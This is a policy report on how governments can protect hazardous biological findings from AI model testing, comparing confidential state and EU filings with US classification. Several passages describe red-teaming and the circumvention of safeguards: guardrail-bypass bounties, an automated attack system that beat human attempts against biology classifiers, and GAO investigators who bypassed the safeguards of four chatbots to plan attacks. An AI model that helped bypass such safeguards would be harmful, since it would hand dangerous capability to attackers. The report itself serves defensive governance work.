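# Confidential Regulatory Reporting Compared with Classification for Protecting Hazardous AI Biological Findings

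## AI biological findings and the two ways governments hold them

Companies that build advanced AI models, along with the contractors and government institutes that test them, check whether a model could help someone make or use a biological weapon. The records of these tests include scores, methods and transcripts of the model's output. A hazardous biological finding is any result, method or model output from such testing whose release could help someone make or use a harmful biological agent. Governments have good reason to want these findings, since officials cannot respond to a danger they don't know about, but each additional copy creates another place from which a finding could leak.

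A government can hold a finding as a confidential filing or classify it. In a confidential filing, the developer reports the finding to a public authority under a law or agreement that limits its release. To classify a finding, an official formally decides that disclosure would damage national security, and fixed rules on access, storage and handling then apply. Classification is decades old and was developed for military and diplomatic secrets. The American AI filing laws date from 2025 and 2026, and legislators wrote them mainly so that regulators and the public could monitor AI companies. Protecting pathogen information from theft seems to have been a secondary concern.

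### How testing produces biological findings

The simplest test is a question set. Specialists write questions on, say, growing a virus or rescuing a failed experiment, and graders check the model's answers against a key and often compare its score with those of human experts. Testers can easily rerun a set on each new model. Similar tests exist for chemistry, such as DualChem, a benchmark that the data company Scale AI published in October 2026 to help government agencies judge a model's chemical risk, as FedScoop reported in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Some subjects are too sensitive to ask about directly, so the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) includes "proxy evaluations for classified materials" in its example methods. These tests use a stand-in for the secret subject.

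In expert red-teaming, biologists use open-ended questions to try to get dangerous help from a model. They often work without the refusals and filters that ordinary users meet, because a refusal would hide what the model can provide. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models for the US Commerce Department, announced in May 2026 that developers frequently give it versions with safeguards reduced or removed. The transcripts can therefore contain the material that the safeguards exist to withhold. Other red-teamers attack the safeguards themselves. OpenAI offers a $50,000 bounty to vetted applicants who try to break its biosafety guardrails, according to Hindustan Times. The finding in that case is a working bypass, which may contain no biology but could still be used to get a good deal of hazardous biological information from the model.

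In a novice uplift trial, researchers give one group of beginners a model, give a comparison group only the internet, and set both the same tasks. The uplift is the difference in performance. Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues studied novice uplift in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), using tasks done on a computer rather than at a laboratory bench. They started from the observation, quoted by Hindustan Times, that strong benchmark scores had left it unclear whether models help novices at all. Trials like this can produce task protocols and chat logs, and the logs may show where beginners got stuck and which advice helped them continue.

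Testers of specialized biological design tools may end up holding an actual design, whereas chatbot testers would hold advice about one. According to Hindustan Times, Stanford University and the Arc Institute announced in August 2026 that AI had helped compose a complete, functional genome, and that 16 of the designs became viruses that infected and killed the bacterium *E. coli*. Viruses of this type attack bacteria, not people.

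Only some findings are dangerous to release. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "information hazard" for a risk that arises when true information spreads to people who can do harm with it. The news that a model outscored virologists on a question set gives an attacker little beyond a reason to try that model, but a transcript of the same model repairing a failed protocol could show the attacker how to make the repair. One afternoon of testing can produce both, so any system of reporting tiers has to start by distinguishing them.

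The share of AI biological findings that are dangerous has probably grown. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) records that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. By August 2026, Anthropic had stated that its Claude Fable 5 model could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. Unlike a model that only repeats textbooks, one that outperforms experts may produce steps that nobody has published, and the test record could then be the only place they are written down.

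### Classification in outline

In the United States the general rules come from Executive Order 13526, which President Obama issued in 2009. Officials mark information Confidential if they expect its disclosure to damage national security, Secret if they expect serious damage, and Top Secret if they expect exceptionally grave damage. (The lowest level shares a word with confidential filings and nothing more. A confidential filing is not classified.)

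Only an original classification authority may make the initial decision to classify information. The President, the Vice President, agency heads and other officials designated by the President hold this power and can delegate it in writing. A company cannot classify its own finding, however dangerous its staff believe it to be. People who later quote or summarize classified material must carry forward its existing markings rather than make a new classification decision.

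Once an official classifies information, anyone who reads or holds it automatically takes on obligations. Each reader needs a security clearance, which the government grants if it decides, after a background investigation, that the person can be trusted with classified information. The reader must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a specific duty that requires the information. Custodians must keep the material in approved containers, rooms and networks and report any loss. An employee who discloses it to the wrong person can lose the clearance and the job, and in some cases go to prison. A company also needs a facility clearance to hold classified material on its own premises. The United Kingdom has a comparable system with its own levels: OFFICIAL, SECRET and TOP SECRET.

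A separate question is whether the US government can classify a finding that a private company produced with its own money. Executive Order 14409, the subject of the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), is also relevant to this question.

### What developers file with the American states

California legislated first. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains, or begins to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Both kinds of developer file with the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES).

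Any frontier developer must send Cal OES a report of a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. The reporting form has four elements:

- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies
- a "short and plain statement" describing it
- whether it was associated with internal use of the model

If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

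A biological test result does not by itself trigger this report. The statute counts expert-level assistance with a biological weapon as a catastrophic risk if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to over $1 billion in damage. But with one exception, an incident requires actual harm from such a risk, or death or injury caused by stolen or altered model weights or a loss of control. The exception is a model that deceives its own developer, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Legislators chose this limit, and *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, lists the narrowing of certain categories to events that "actually result in harm" among the changes that answered opponents' concerns. So if a company's red team extracts a complete protocol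 in March and the company fixes the model in April, it has no incident to report on a plain reading of the statute.

Such a result would more likely reach the state in the other filing, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from a large frontier developer's internal use of its own models. The developer must send this summary to Cal OES every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it specifies. An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public, but the committee notes that legislators replaced publication with confidential summaries.

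SB 53, whose full text is in AGORA's public archive of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025), exempts both incident reports and internal-use reports from the California Public Records Act. Cal OES must also take "all necessary precautions" to limit access to internal-use reports to personnel with a specific need to know. That limit does not explicitly mention incident reports, which Cal OES may transmit to other public bodies.

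Test results on a model that is about to go on the market are handled in a third way. A large frontier developer summarizes its risk assessments in a public transparency report, from which it may redact details to protect public safety or national security. If it does, it must keep the unredacted information for five years, but the act does not require it to send that version to Cal OES. The complete account therefore stays in the developer's copy, meaning the records of the company or tester that produced the finding.

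New York's law closely follows California's, including its definition of an incident. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers must report incidents to a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services. They have 72 hours to do so, compared with 15 days in California, a difference that the law firm Wiley highlights as a marked departure in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Large developers must also submit quarterly summaries of internal-use assessments, and the office must take reasonable precautions to restrict these to "personnel authorized to know."

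The RAISE Act's confidentiality clause plainly exempts incident reports from New York's freedom-of-information law, but its exemption for internal-use assessments is flawed. It refers to reports under section 1421, while the duty to send summaries of the assessments is in section 1422. A court would probably read the exemption as legislators meant it, but someone who wanted the summaries could argue that it doesn't cover them. The office may also write rules that add reporting requirements, including information after an incident, so New York's filings could become more detailed than the statute now requires.

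Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to a summary by the technology vendor Carahsoft. The Act requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours to both the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General. The quarterly internal-use summaries go to the agency, and only people with a specific need to know may access them.

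Illinois has the broadest freedom-of-information exemptions of the three states because they also cover auditors' papers. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance. The auditor may see unredacted material, but the developer can require the auditor to review it on the developer's premises and forbid copying or note-taking. The act specifies no conditions this strict for the state officials who read the filings.

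### Summaries and full technical records

None of the three statutes sets minimum requirements for what the internal-use summary must contain. A developer could write that it tested a model for biological misuse, found a capability of concern and added safeguards, and leave out every prompt, output and protocol. A full technical record would include these details because another expert needs them to check the conclusion, but an attacker would want them for much the same reason. A summary can therefore be fairly safe to hold but leave a regulator unable to tell whether the developer judged its results correctly.

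The European Union asks for a much fuller record. Its AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, who can show compliance by signing the voluntary Code of Practice. A signatory gives the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for these models, a Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if it has sent an interim report. The Model Report contains all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, with the tests, tasks and scoring methods behind them. It also includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. If a particular model run materially informs the understanding of a risk, the signatory must supply that run as well, which for a biological evaluation could mean supplying the hazardous transcript itself.

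The signatory sends all this without redactions, unless national security laws that apply to it require them. An American company might therefore have to withhold from the EU a finding that the US government had classified. The public sees only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk.

Signatories also report serious incidents. The initial report is due within two to 15 days, depending on the type of harm. For example, the deadline is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. The final report includes a root-cause analysis that describes the model's outputs and the inputs that led to them. Article 78 of the AI Act requires recipients to respect the confidentiality of the information they obtain and protect it with adequate cybersecurity measures.

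In practice, the European reports may be less uniform than this suggests. GovAI's October 2026 technical report, *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, finds that providers keep considerable discretion over how they evaluate, document and communicate biological risks. It also finds that differences in methods, baselines and formats make the results hard to compare.

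### Voluntary submissions to government testers

CAISI evaluates AI models under agreements with the laboratories that develop them. In May 2026 it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated older ones, so all five major American laboratories take part, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. It often receives the model itself, so government evaluators produce their own findings. Experts from other agencies may take part through the interagency TRAINS Taskforce, and according to CAISI's announcement, the agreements support testing in classified environments.

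That announcement contains no confidentiality terms, and no statute has a clause written for these submissions. The center itself lacked permanent legal standing in May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. A developer therefore has to rely on its own agreement and on general federal law.

The institution has also been changing. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In November 2026, *AP sources* (2026), carried by PBS News, reported that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), from ABC News, added that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. These changes make it harder for a developer to predict who will read a submission, though they do not show that one has leaked.

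The UK AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, likewise tests models by agreement with developers. No act of Parliament requires developers to submit anything to the institute, and none contains a confidentiality clause specific to what they submit. British testing may soon produce more findings, since the government set up an AI Biosecurity Lab in autumn 2026 with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times.

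### Five safeguards

The table compares these channels with classification on five safeguards. Clearances determine who is trusted to read sensitive material. Need-to-know limits each item to cleared people whose duties require it. Criminal penalties apply to anyone who discloses material without authorization. Secure storage keeps outsiders and unauthorized colleagues away from the files, and auditing means checking afterwards who opened them. The table covers only the rules particular to each regime, though general criminal, employment and trade-secret law can also apply.

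| Regime | Clearance | Need-to-know | Criminal penalty for disclosure | Secure storage | Audit of access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US classification | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, detailed rules | Yes |
| California SB 53 | No | Internal-use reports | No | General duty, internal-use reports | No |
| New York RAISE Act | No | Internal-use reports ("authorized to know") | No | General duty, internal-use reports | No |
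| Illinois SB 315 | No | Internal-use reports | No | General duty, internal-use reports | No |
| EU Code and Article 78 | No | No | No | General cybersecurity duty | No |
| CAISI and UK institute | Only for classified work | No statutory rule | No dedicated offense | No statutory rule | No statutory rule |

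## Sorting findings by what their release would do

Few records from biological testing need all five safeguards. To identify those that do, a developer or official has to ask who could use the material, how long it would stay useful, and whether fixing the model would end the danger.

### Four kinds of finding

A capability score is a model's result on a test. A threshold judgment is the developer's conclusion about whether the model has a capability the developer agreed in advance to treat as dangerous. A leak of either mainly draws attackers to that model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, a brief from an industry body of AI developers, warns of such "attention hazards", where publicity about misuse could encourage it. The leaked information becomes less useful to attackers as other models reach the same level. The developer can also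 make it less useful by strengthening the safeguards on the public version, although the score still applies to the underlying model.

If test questions leak and a developer trains a model on them, deliberately or by accident, the model's score no longer measures its ability. An attacker can also learn from the questions which steps specialists think matter and, if the answers leak too, get the solutions. Writing new questions restores the test, but the attacker still has the leaked information. Questions about general laboratory skills would help an attacker much less than questions about a particular pathogen.

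Anyone with an account can use a safeguard bypass, often without biological training. Its usefulness depends on what the safeguards blocked. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the model launched with almost all biology queries blocked, so a bypass could open up nearly the whole subject. The danger lasts until the developer fixes the flaw. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the flaw may never be fully fixed, because a patch won't reach copies that other people already run.

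Keeping a bypass secret also doesn't stop someone else from finding it. Between April and September 2026, Anthropic ran bounties for attacks on its biological weapons classifiers, the filters that screen a model's traffic for dangerous content. It then ran an automated attack system on the same eight questions and three generations of filters. The company reported in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that the system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 pairings of question and filter generation. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months. An outsider would probably find this harder, since Anthropic could suspend an outsider's accounts but has no reason to suspend its own. Even so, a developer that hides a working bypass should use the secrecy to repair it, and may not have much time.

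The fourth kind is technical output about a pathogen that the model produced, such as a design, a method or troubleshooting advice. Novices may be unable to carry out a procedure just from reading it, so people who already have laboratories and training gain the most. Anthropic cites the US intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment, which judges that several states likely maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programs. Anthropic warns that access to a frontier model's raw capabilities could accelerate these programs.

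Repairing a model does not affect saved copies of its earlier technical answers, which can stay useful until someone develops a defense. The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), a republished New York Times story, quotes a Google spokesperson as saying that the company's newest models would no longer answer the "more serious" inquiries, including a request for a virus protocol. The repair may also be incomplete, since the story mentions a new report that found Google's latest model worse than other leading bots at refusing high-risk biological prompts.

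Three generic findings cover most of what a reporting channel has to handle:

- Finding A: a model has crossed a capability threshold. The record contains the score, the human baseline and the developer's judgment, but no transcripts.
- Finding B: a safeguard bypass that still works on a model in public use, described in enough detail for someone to repeat it.
- Finding C: new technical output about a pathogen, which a model produced during testing and which nobody has published.

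Most leaks of test questions damage the test, but a set of questions with hazardous answers needs much the same protection as finding C. Finding A stops being sensitive fairly quickly, B stays sensitive until the problem is fixed, and C may always be sensitive, so a channel that is good enough for A could be a poor choice for C.

### The Frontier Model Forum's reporting tiers

The Frontier Model Forum sorts the contents of an evaluation report into three tiers. Anyone may see Tier 1. Developers share Tier 2 with trusted networks, which can include government agencies, selected researchers, other developers and key vendors. Tier 3 stays with the parties responsible for guarding against the risk, such as the developer and, when appropriate, a government agency. Under this precautionary approach, a developer should share information more widely only when it is highly confident that doing so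 will not create a hazard.

The last column of the table shows which rows the Forum marks as results-dependent, meaning that a worrying result could move the information to a different tier.

| Information | Tier | Recommendation | Results-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research question | 1 | State it without hazardous detail about the threat | No |
| Scientific domain | 1 | Name the field and, in general terms, the sub-field | No |
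| High-level evaluation methods | 1 | Give the type of test and, for a benchmark, one sample question with hazards redacted | No |
| Public benchmark methods | 1 | Report in full | No |
| Participant profile | 1 | Describe participants' biology expertise and experience with the model | No |
| Models tested | 1 | Name them, without drawing undue attention to an especially vulnerable one | Yes |
| Task examples | 1 | Publish harmless ones and keep hazardous ones in Tier 2 or 3 | Yes |
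| Analysis methodology | 1 | Explain the calculations well enough for others to assess them | Yes |
| Key high-level findings | 1 | Give accuracy, general risk level and human baseline | Yes |
| Public benchmark results | 1 | Report in full | No |
| Study limitations | 1 | Admit problems such as weak statistics or biased data | No |
| Fully specified threat models | 2 | Share with trusted contacts, and keep the gravest mostly private | Yes |
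| In-depth evaluation methods | 2 | Share detailed designs, including sensitive or proprietary material | No |
| Detailed analysis of results | 2 | Share what the results imply about real harm | Yes |
| Model enhancements | 2 | Share how testers raised the model's performance, for example by fine-tuning | Yes |
| Specific model vulnerabilities | 3 | Tell only those who need the information to make a decision | Yes |
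| Training data | 3 | Keep private the data that improved the model's biology scores | No |
| Private datasets | 3 | Limit to developers, evaluators and national security bodies that need them | No |

Finding A belongs mostly in Tier 1, because developers following the brief would publish a general risk level before and after safeguards. A developer might still withhold the details behind that rating.

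Finding B is a specific model vulnerability and belongs in Tier 3. The Forum would allow wider sharing once the developer patches the vulnerability "or after a preset amount of time," for which it suggests 12 months. Read literally, this would let an unpatched vulnerability reach more people after a year. The Forum presumably had a trusted audience in mind, since elsewhere the brief advises against publishing an exploitable vulnerability before the developer patches it. Even so, the rule would be safer if wider sharing depended only on the patch.

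Finding C has no row because the Forum built its tiers around the parts of a test report, such as methods, participants and scores, and a dangerous answer from the model isn't one of them. The closest guidance is a caveat that a high-level finding may be too sensitive to publish if it confirms a specific new biological threat. A developer would have to treat the output as Tier 3 by analogy.

The brief also sets no conditions on how government agencies store the findings they receive or choose who reads them, although agencies are among the recipients in both Tier 2 and Tier 3. A developer could follow the brief and still send finding C to an agency with no secure network.

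### RAND's disclosure questions

*Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) sets out a way to judge each research project by its likely consequences. Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organization, wrote it to help RAND's biosecurity center decide what to publish. It has not been peer reviewed. The head of a project answers up to 10 questions with the proposal and another 16 within eight weeks of starting, or by the project's midpoint if sooner. The team goes through both sets of questions again before publication, in case the work has produced an unexpected hazard.

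The questions cover these matters:

- whether the project is likely to discover a new type of information hazard, create a new instance of a known type, or amplify an existing one
- what the concerning information is, what harm it could cause, who could exploit it and how severe the harm would be
- how the team could reduce the risk, and how it plans to release the results
- what benefits the information could bring, including defenses against the same harm, and what restricting it would cost
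- how novel and accessible the information is, and how likely its misuse is
- whether export controls apply, and whether anyone could prevent misuse, detect it early or trace it to the person responsible

The team answers questions about likelihood and consequence on a scale from 1 to 5, averages the scores for each, and looks up the two averages in a five-by-five grid. A low-risk project needs no restriction. For an intermediate-risk project, such as one that scores 3 for likelihood and 2 for consequence, the team publishes the results without the methodology or sensitive datasets. For a high-risk project, it shares results only with selected people who need to know, and if the risk is critical, it does not do the research. Managers make the final decision and can consult a panel of experts on difficult cases.

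Atanda and colleagues acknowledge that the grid is least reliable for unlikely but severe events. A 0.01% chance and a 1% chance of the same disaster can fall in the same box, although the expected harm differs a hundredfold. This is a serious limitation for finding C, where the worry is a small chance of a very large outbreak. They recommend more careful judgment for such cases, possibly with a direct calculation of expected harm. Deciding not to do the research is also a less useful option in AI testing, because testers may not know that an answer is dangerous until the model has produced it.

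### STREAM and the disagreements over disclosure

STREAM, a reporting standard that Tegan McCaslin and colleagues published in 2025, begins with a presumption of openness. It sets out what an AI company's public model report should include about its chemical and biological tests, so that outsiders can judge whether the tests support the company's conclusions. The items include the number of questions, the scoring method, the human baseline and the techniques testers used to get the model's best performance. A developer can usually report facts like these even when it cannot publish the questions or the model's answers. But STREAM covers public reports and does not provide a protected channel for what the developer leaves out.

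The sharpest disagreement is over those performance techniques, which the Frontier Model Forum calls model enhancements. STREAM would have developers describe them publicly, while the Forum puts them in Tier 2. Both positions have good reasons, since readers need to know how hard the testers tried before concluding from a low score that a model is safe, but an attacker could copy a technique that worked. The Forum concedes that many experts favor publication and that it found no consensus. It suggests developers might publish the hours they spent or the general approach, which seems a reasonable compromise for most tests.

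Some of the experts behind the Forum's brief would also base the amount of disclosure on the result. They want developers to disclose more when claiming that a model lacks a dangerous capability, because outsiders need to check the claim and the evidence should contain little that an attacker could use. When a model crosses a threshold, researchers may publish little more than the overall risk level. The public would then get the least detail about the models that should worry it most, so it matters more that somebody in government can read the rest.

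Sending the rest to a government also carries a risk. One member of RAND's expert panel thought it very difficult to control how information spreads once the government has it, even on a need-to-know basis. Atanda and colleagues offer no cases to support this opinion, but it applies to both confidential filings and classified documents. The Forum's brief does not mention the problem.

How much harm text alone can do is also uncertain. Atanda and colleagues point to al-Qaeda's deputy leader, who began a biological weapons program in 2001 after studying Western biomedical books and journals. His group used the open literature to equip a basic laboratory, so publication did help, but the group never carried out the attack it planned. An AI model that can answer follow-up questions may be more useful to such a group than journals, which is one reason to be cautious about applying the historical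 record to finding C.

### What the model can produce again

The Forum's tiers, RAND's questions and STREAM all deal with what people write down and share, but protecting a document does not stop the model from producing the same information again. Suppose a developer files finding C and destroys every other copy, and the agency locks the file in a vault. Anyone who can use the same model without its safeguards may still get much the same answer if they think to ask a similar question. Such a person could be a tester, a contractor, someone with a working bypass or a thief who has taken the weights.

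Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its biological weapons classifiers had not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate their answers, from May 2025 to April 2026. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes the episode using the company's risk report. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors had vetted them, and many vendors lacked screening that could stop even the less capable class of attacker that Anthropic plans for. The company wrote that an attacker could probably have been hired at one of its vendors.

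The cause was a flag meant only for internal use. It switched off both blocking and logging, so nobody could find a dangerous exchange later without going back to the raw transcripts. Anthropic eventually did so by running Claude Sonnet 5 over every message humans sent in the period. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Constantin reports that 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate red-teaming.

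These figures suggest that few contractors, if any, were looking for help with a weapon. But they depend on Sonnet 5 recognizing disguised requests, and Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors can make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary on the document, notes that the company was mainly concerned about the likelihood of other mistakes like this one. The commentary also mentions a separate incident in which a few contractors obtained a key that gave them unrestricted conversations with another model, Mythos Preview. Anthropic reviewed the logs and considered the risk low.

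The document is still worth protecting because it may include an expert's confirmation that a particular answer from the model is correct and dangerous. An attacker who has only the model may not be able to tell which of its answers are right, and stealing the file would let them skip that search. But the model itself could also reveal the information, so an agency that receives finding C should also ask the developer which people can still use the model without its filters.

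### Separating the layers of a finding

An authority can release part of a finding and withhold the rest. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts audits for the US Congress, did this in a report dated 16 October 2026 and released on 18 November. According to MeriTalk (2026), its investigators covertly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT that spring. They used two of the platforms to plan an attack with an explosive device and the other two to plan an attack on the electrical grid. They bypassed the safeguards on all four and got usable information from each in less than 12 hours of testing.

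GAO published those results and its conclusion that the plans were largely viable. It withheld the prompts and bypass methods, and its detailed findings do not identify the individual platforms. The scenarios did not involve biology, but an agency could divide a biological finding the same way. For finding B, it could announce that a bypass exists and send the method only to the developer. For finding C, it could describe the general area of concern and restrict the output.

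An attacker can still learn from the public layer that four named services all failed within hours, but not how they failed. Withholding the rest makes the result harder to check. The investigators had drawn on outside sources and their own experience as well as the platforms' answers. OpenAI asked GAO to clarify where details in the plans had come from, and GAO pointed to additional information in its methodology. An outsider would have trouble judging how much the model had contributed without seeing the prompts and answers.

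Separation works less well when the result alone is hazardous. If finding C showed that something biologists had long considered impractical could be done, even a one-line announcement might prompt a capable laboratory to try it.

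## Establishing whether a finding can be classified at all

Under American law, the government cannot classify a finding only because it is dangerous. It must also have a connection to the information, such as having funded it, and a company that tests its own model with its own money usually doesn't create that connection. Finding C, new technical output about a pathogen, may therefore not be classifiable if it came from such a test, even though it looks like an obvious candidate.

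### The four conditions for classification

The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) still governs classification. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) oversees the system across the government, and its director described the order as the source of the current rules in ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026). Information must meet four conditions before anyone can classify it:

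- An official with original classification authority makes the decision.
- The US government owns or controls the information, or produced it, or someone else produced it for the government.
- The information concerns a subject that the order lists.
- The official determines that unauthorized disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

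Finding C would easily meet the subject condition, because the order's list includes the development, production and use of weapons of mass destruction. The order defines those weapons by reference to a surveillance statute, whose definition covers biological agents capable of harming large numbers of people. Finding B, a working safeguard bypass, might qualify as a vulnerability of a system relating to national security. An official would probably have to rely on the broad heading of scientific and technological matters to classify finding A, the news that a model has crossed a capability threshold.

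The damage condition is harder to meet for A than for C. An official could describe what a terrorist group or a foreign weapons program might do with a new method, but would struggle to explain how a test score causes harm. The order requires officials to leave information unclassified if there is significant doubt about the need to classify it. It also bars them from classifying basic scientific research not clearly related to national security, and from using classification to hide lawbreaking, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition.

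Models often reach a hazardous answer by combining published facts. Such an answer might still be classifiable, because officials can classify a compilation of unclassified items if the combination reveals something that meets the order's standards and that the items do not reveal separately. A protocol drawn from 30 open papers could qualify.

Classification also expires, usually after 10 years if the official cannot choose an earlier date. The official can extend that period to 25 years at the outset. Information that would clearly reveal key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction can stay classified for longer. Finding C may remain dangerous for as long as no defense exists, so an official would want to consider at the outset whether it fits that exception.

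### A finding made with private money

Suppose a developer's own staff obtain finding C on the company's servers, with no government contract or government testers involved. The government does not own the finding and did not produce it, and nobody produced it for the government. Control is the only remaining basis for classification, and the government has no control over the finding while the developer keeps it to itself. Even an official who was certain that the finding was dangerous would have no power to classify it.

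Filing a report makes the question less clear, because Executive Order 13526 does not define control. Its 1995 predecessor, Executive Order 12958, defined control as the authority of the originating agency, or its successor, to regulate access to information. A company's report would not have met that definition merely by reaching an agency, since the agency did not originate it. Without the definition, an agency can plausibly argue that it controls any report in its files and may classify that copy. It would be much harder to argue that the agency also controls the original on the developer's servers.

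State officials have no original classification authority, and the federal government does not control a report in the files of Cal OES, California's emergency services office. A federal official could therefore consider classifying the report only after a federal agency had obtained a copy.

Many developers also work for the government. OpenAI, for example, has a contract to provide AI services on the Defense Department's classified systems, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). Under Executive Order 13526, contractors, licensees and grantees who originate information they believe requires classification must protect it and promptly send it to an agency with the relevant expertise and authority. The agency then has 30 days to decide whether to classify it.

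The order defines "information" as material that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. The procedure therefore probably applies only to work with such a connection and not to a contractor's unrelated private work, although a contractor could read it more broadly. A developer that wanted an official opinion on finding C could still approach an agency voluntarily.

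### Findings from government contracts and tests

If an agency pays a company to test a model for biological misuse, the company produces the results for the government. An official may then classify them if they meet the subject and damage conditions. Under the same conditions, an official may classify transcripts that government evaluators at CAISI produce when they run a developer's unreleased model.

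Classifying the transcript does not classify the model, which still belongs to the company. If the company's testers later get the same answer without having seen the government's record, their result is private information. But a cleared employee who had read the classified transcript would have to carry its markings over to any restatement. An agency might struggle to tell whether a repeated result was independent, especially at a company where a few cleared employees work alongside many uncleared ones.

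Joint projects are even more ambiguous, because government biologists might write the questions while the developer supplies the model, the computing and half the graders. The participants can avoid a dispute by agreeing before the test on who will own the results and who may keep copies.

A cleared employee who thinks an agency has classified a finding wrongly can challenge the decision, first within the agency and then before an interagency appeals panel. ISOO reports that the panel has more than 1,200 appeals waiting, over half of them because an agency missed a deadline. A developer that disputes a classification decision is therefore unlikely to get a quick answer.

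### Restricted Data and private creators

Nuclear weapons information follows different rules. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines Restricted Data as all data concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of the nuclear material that fuels them, and the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified it. Information can meet this definition even if the government doesn't own it and no official has decided to restrict it. Lawyers call such information "born secret." Executive Order 13526 leaves its handling to the Act.

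The government has applied this law to private work. In 2001 the Energy Department classified SILEX, a process an Australian company had developed for enriching uranium with lasers. The law's power over publishers is less certain. In 1979 the government persuaded a federal judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, though its author had worked from unclassified sources. It dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no appeals court decided whether the restriction was constitutional.

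Biology has no equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act, and only Congress could create one. If a model produced new details of a nuclear weapon during a private test, they could be Restricted Data immediately, and the company would have legal duties in handling them. It would have no comparable duty for a pathogen design that might kill as many people.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, regard the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for classifying sensitive AI research, but note that much of the science behind the atomic bomb was public and that building one required infrastructure only a government could supply. The difficulty of getting nuclear material may have done as much as secrecy to keep the bomb from terrorists. Biological work needs far less infrastructure, which makes the information more important to protect. That information also has far more legitimate users, so a born-secret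 rule for pathogens could cover a great deal of ordinary medical research.

### What the nuclear agency could tell Anthropic

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, faced these rules when it helped Anthropic build a filter for nuclear conversations. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that President Biden had already directed the Energy Department and other agencies to conduct AI safety tests in classified settings.

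Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes how NNSA staff red-teamed Claude models in a secure environment for a year. The staff then listed indicators that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. They wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's team could read, and the company turned it into a classifier.

NNSA also supplied example prompts, which Anthropic used to generate hundreds of synthetic test cases. Anthropic ran these through the classifier and sent NNSA the results. NNSA checked the labels, and Anthropic refined the classifier and repeated the process. This also meant that Anthropic didn't have to hand over its users' conversations.

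Anthropic therefore learned which signs concerned NNSA and whether its classifier had recognized them. NNSA kept other information classified. Neither organization has publicly said what that information was, but it presumably included technical details that explain why some conversations are more dangerous than others. Without those details, Anthropic's engineers could not check for themselves whether the list of signs omitted a serious danger.

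In preliminary testing, the classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful synthetic conversations and raised no false alarms. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) notes that it mistook the other 5.2% for benign ones. In real use, the classifier flagged some harmless discussions of the news when events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, cleared them.

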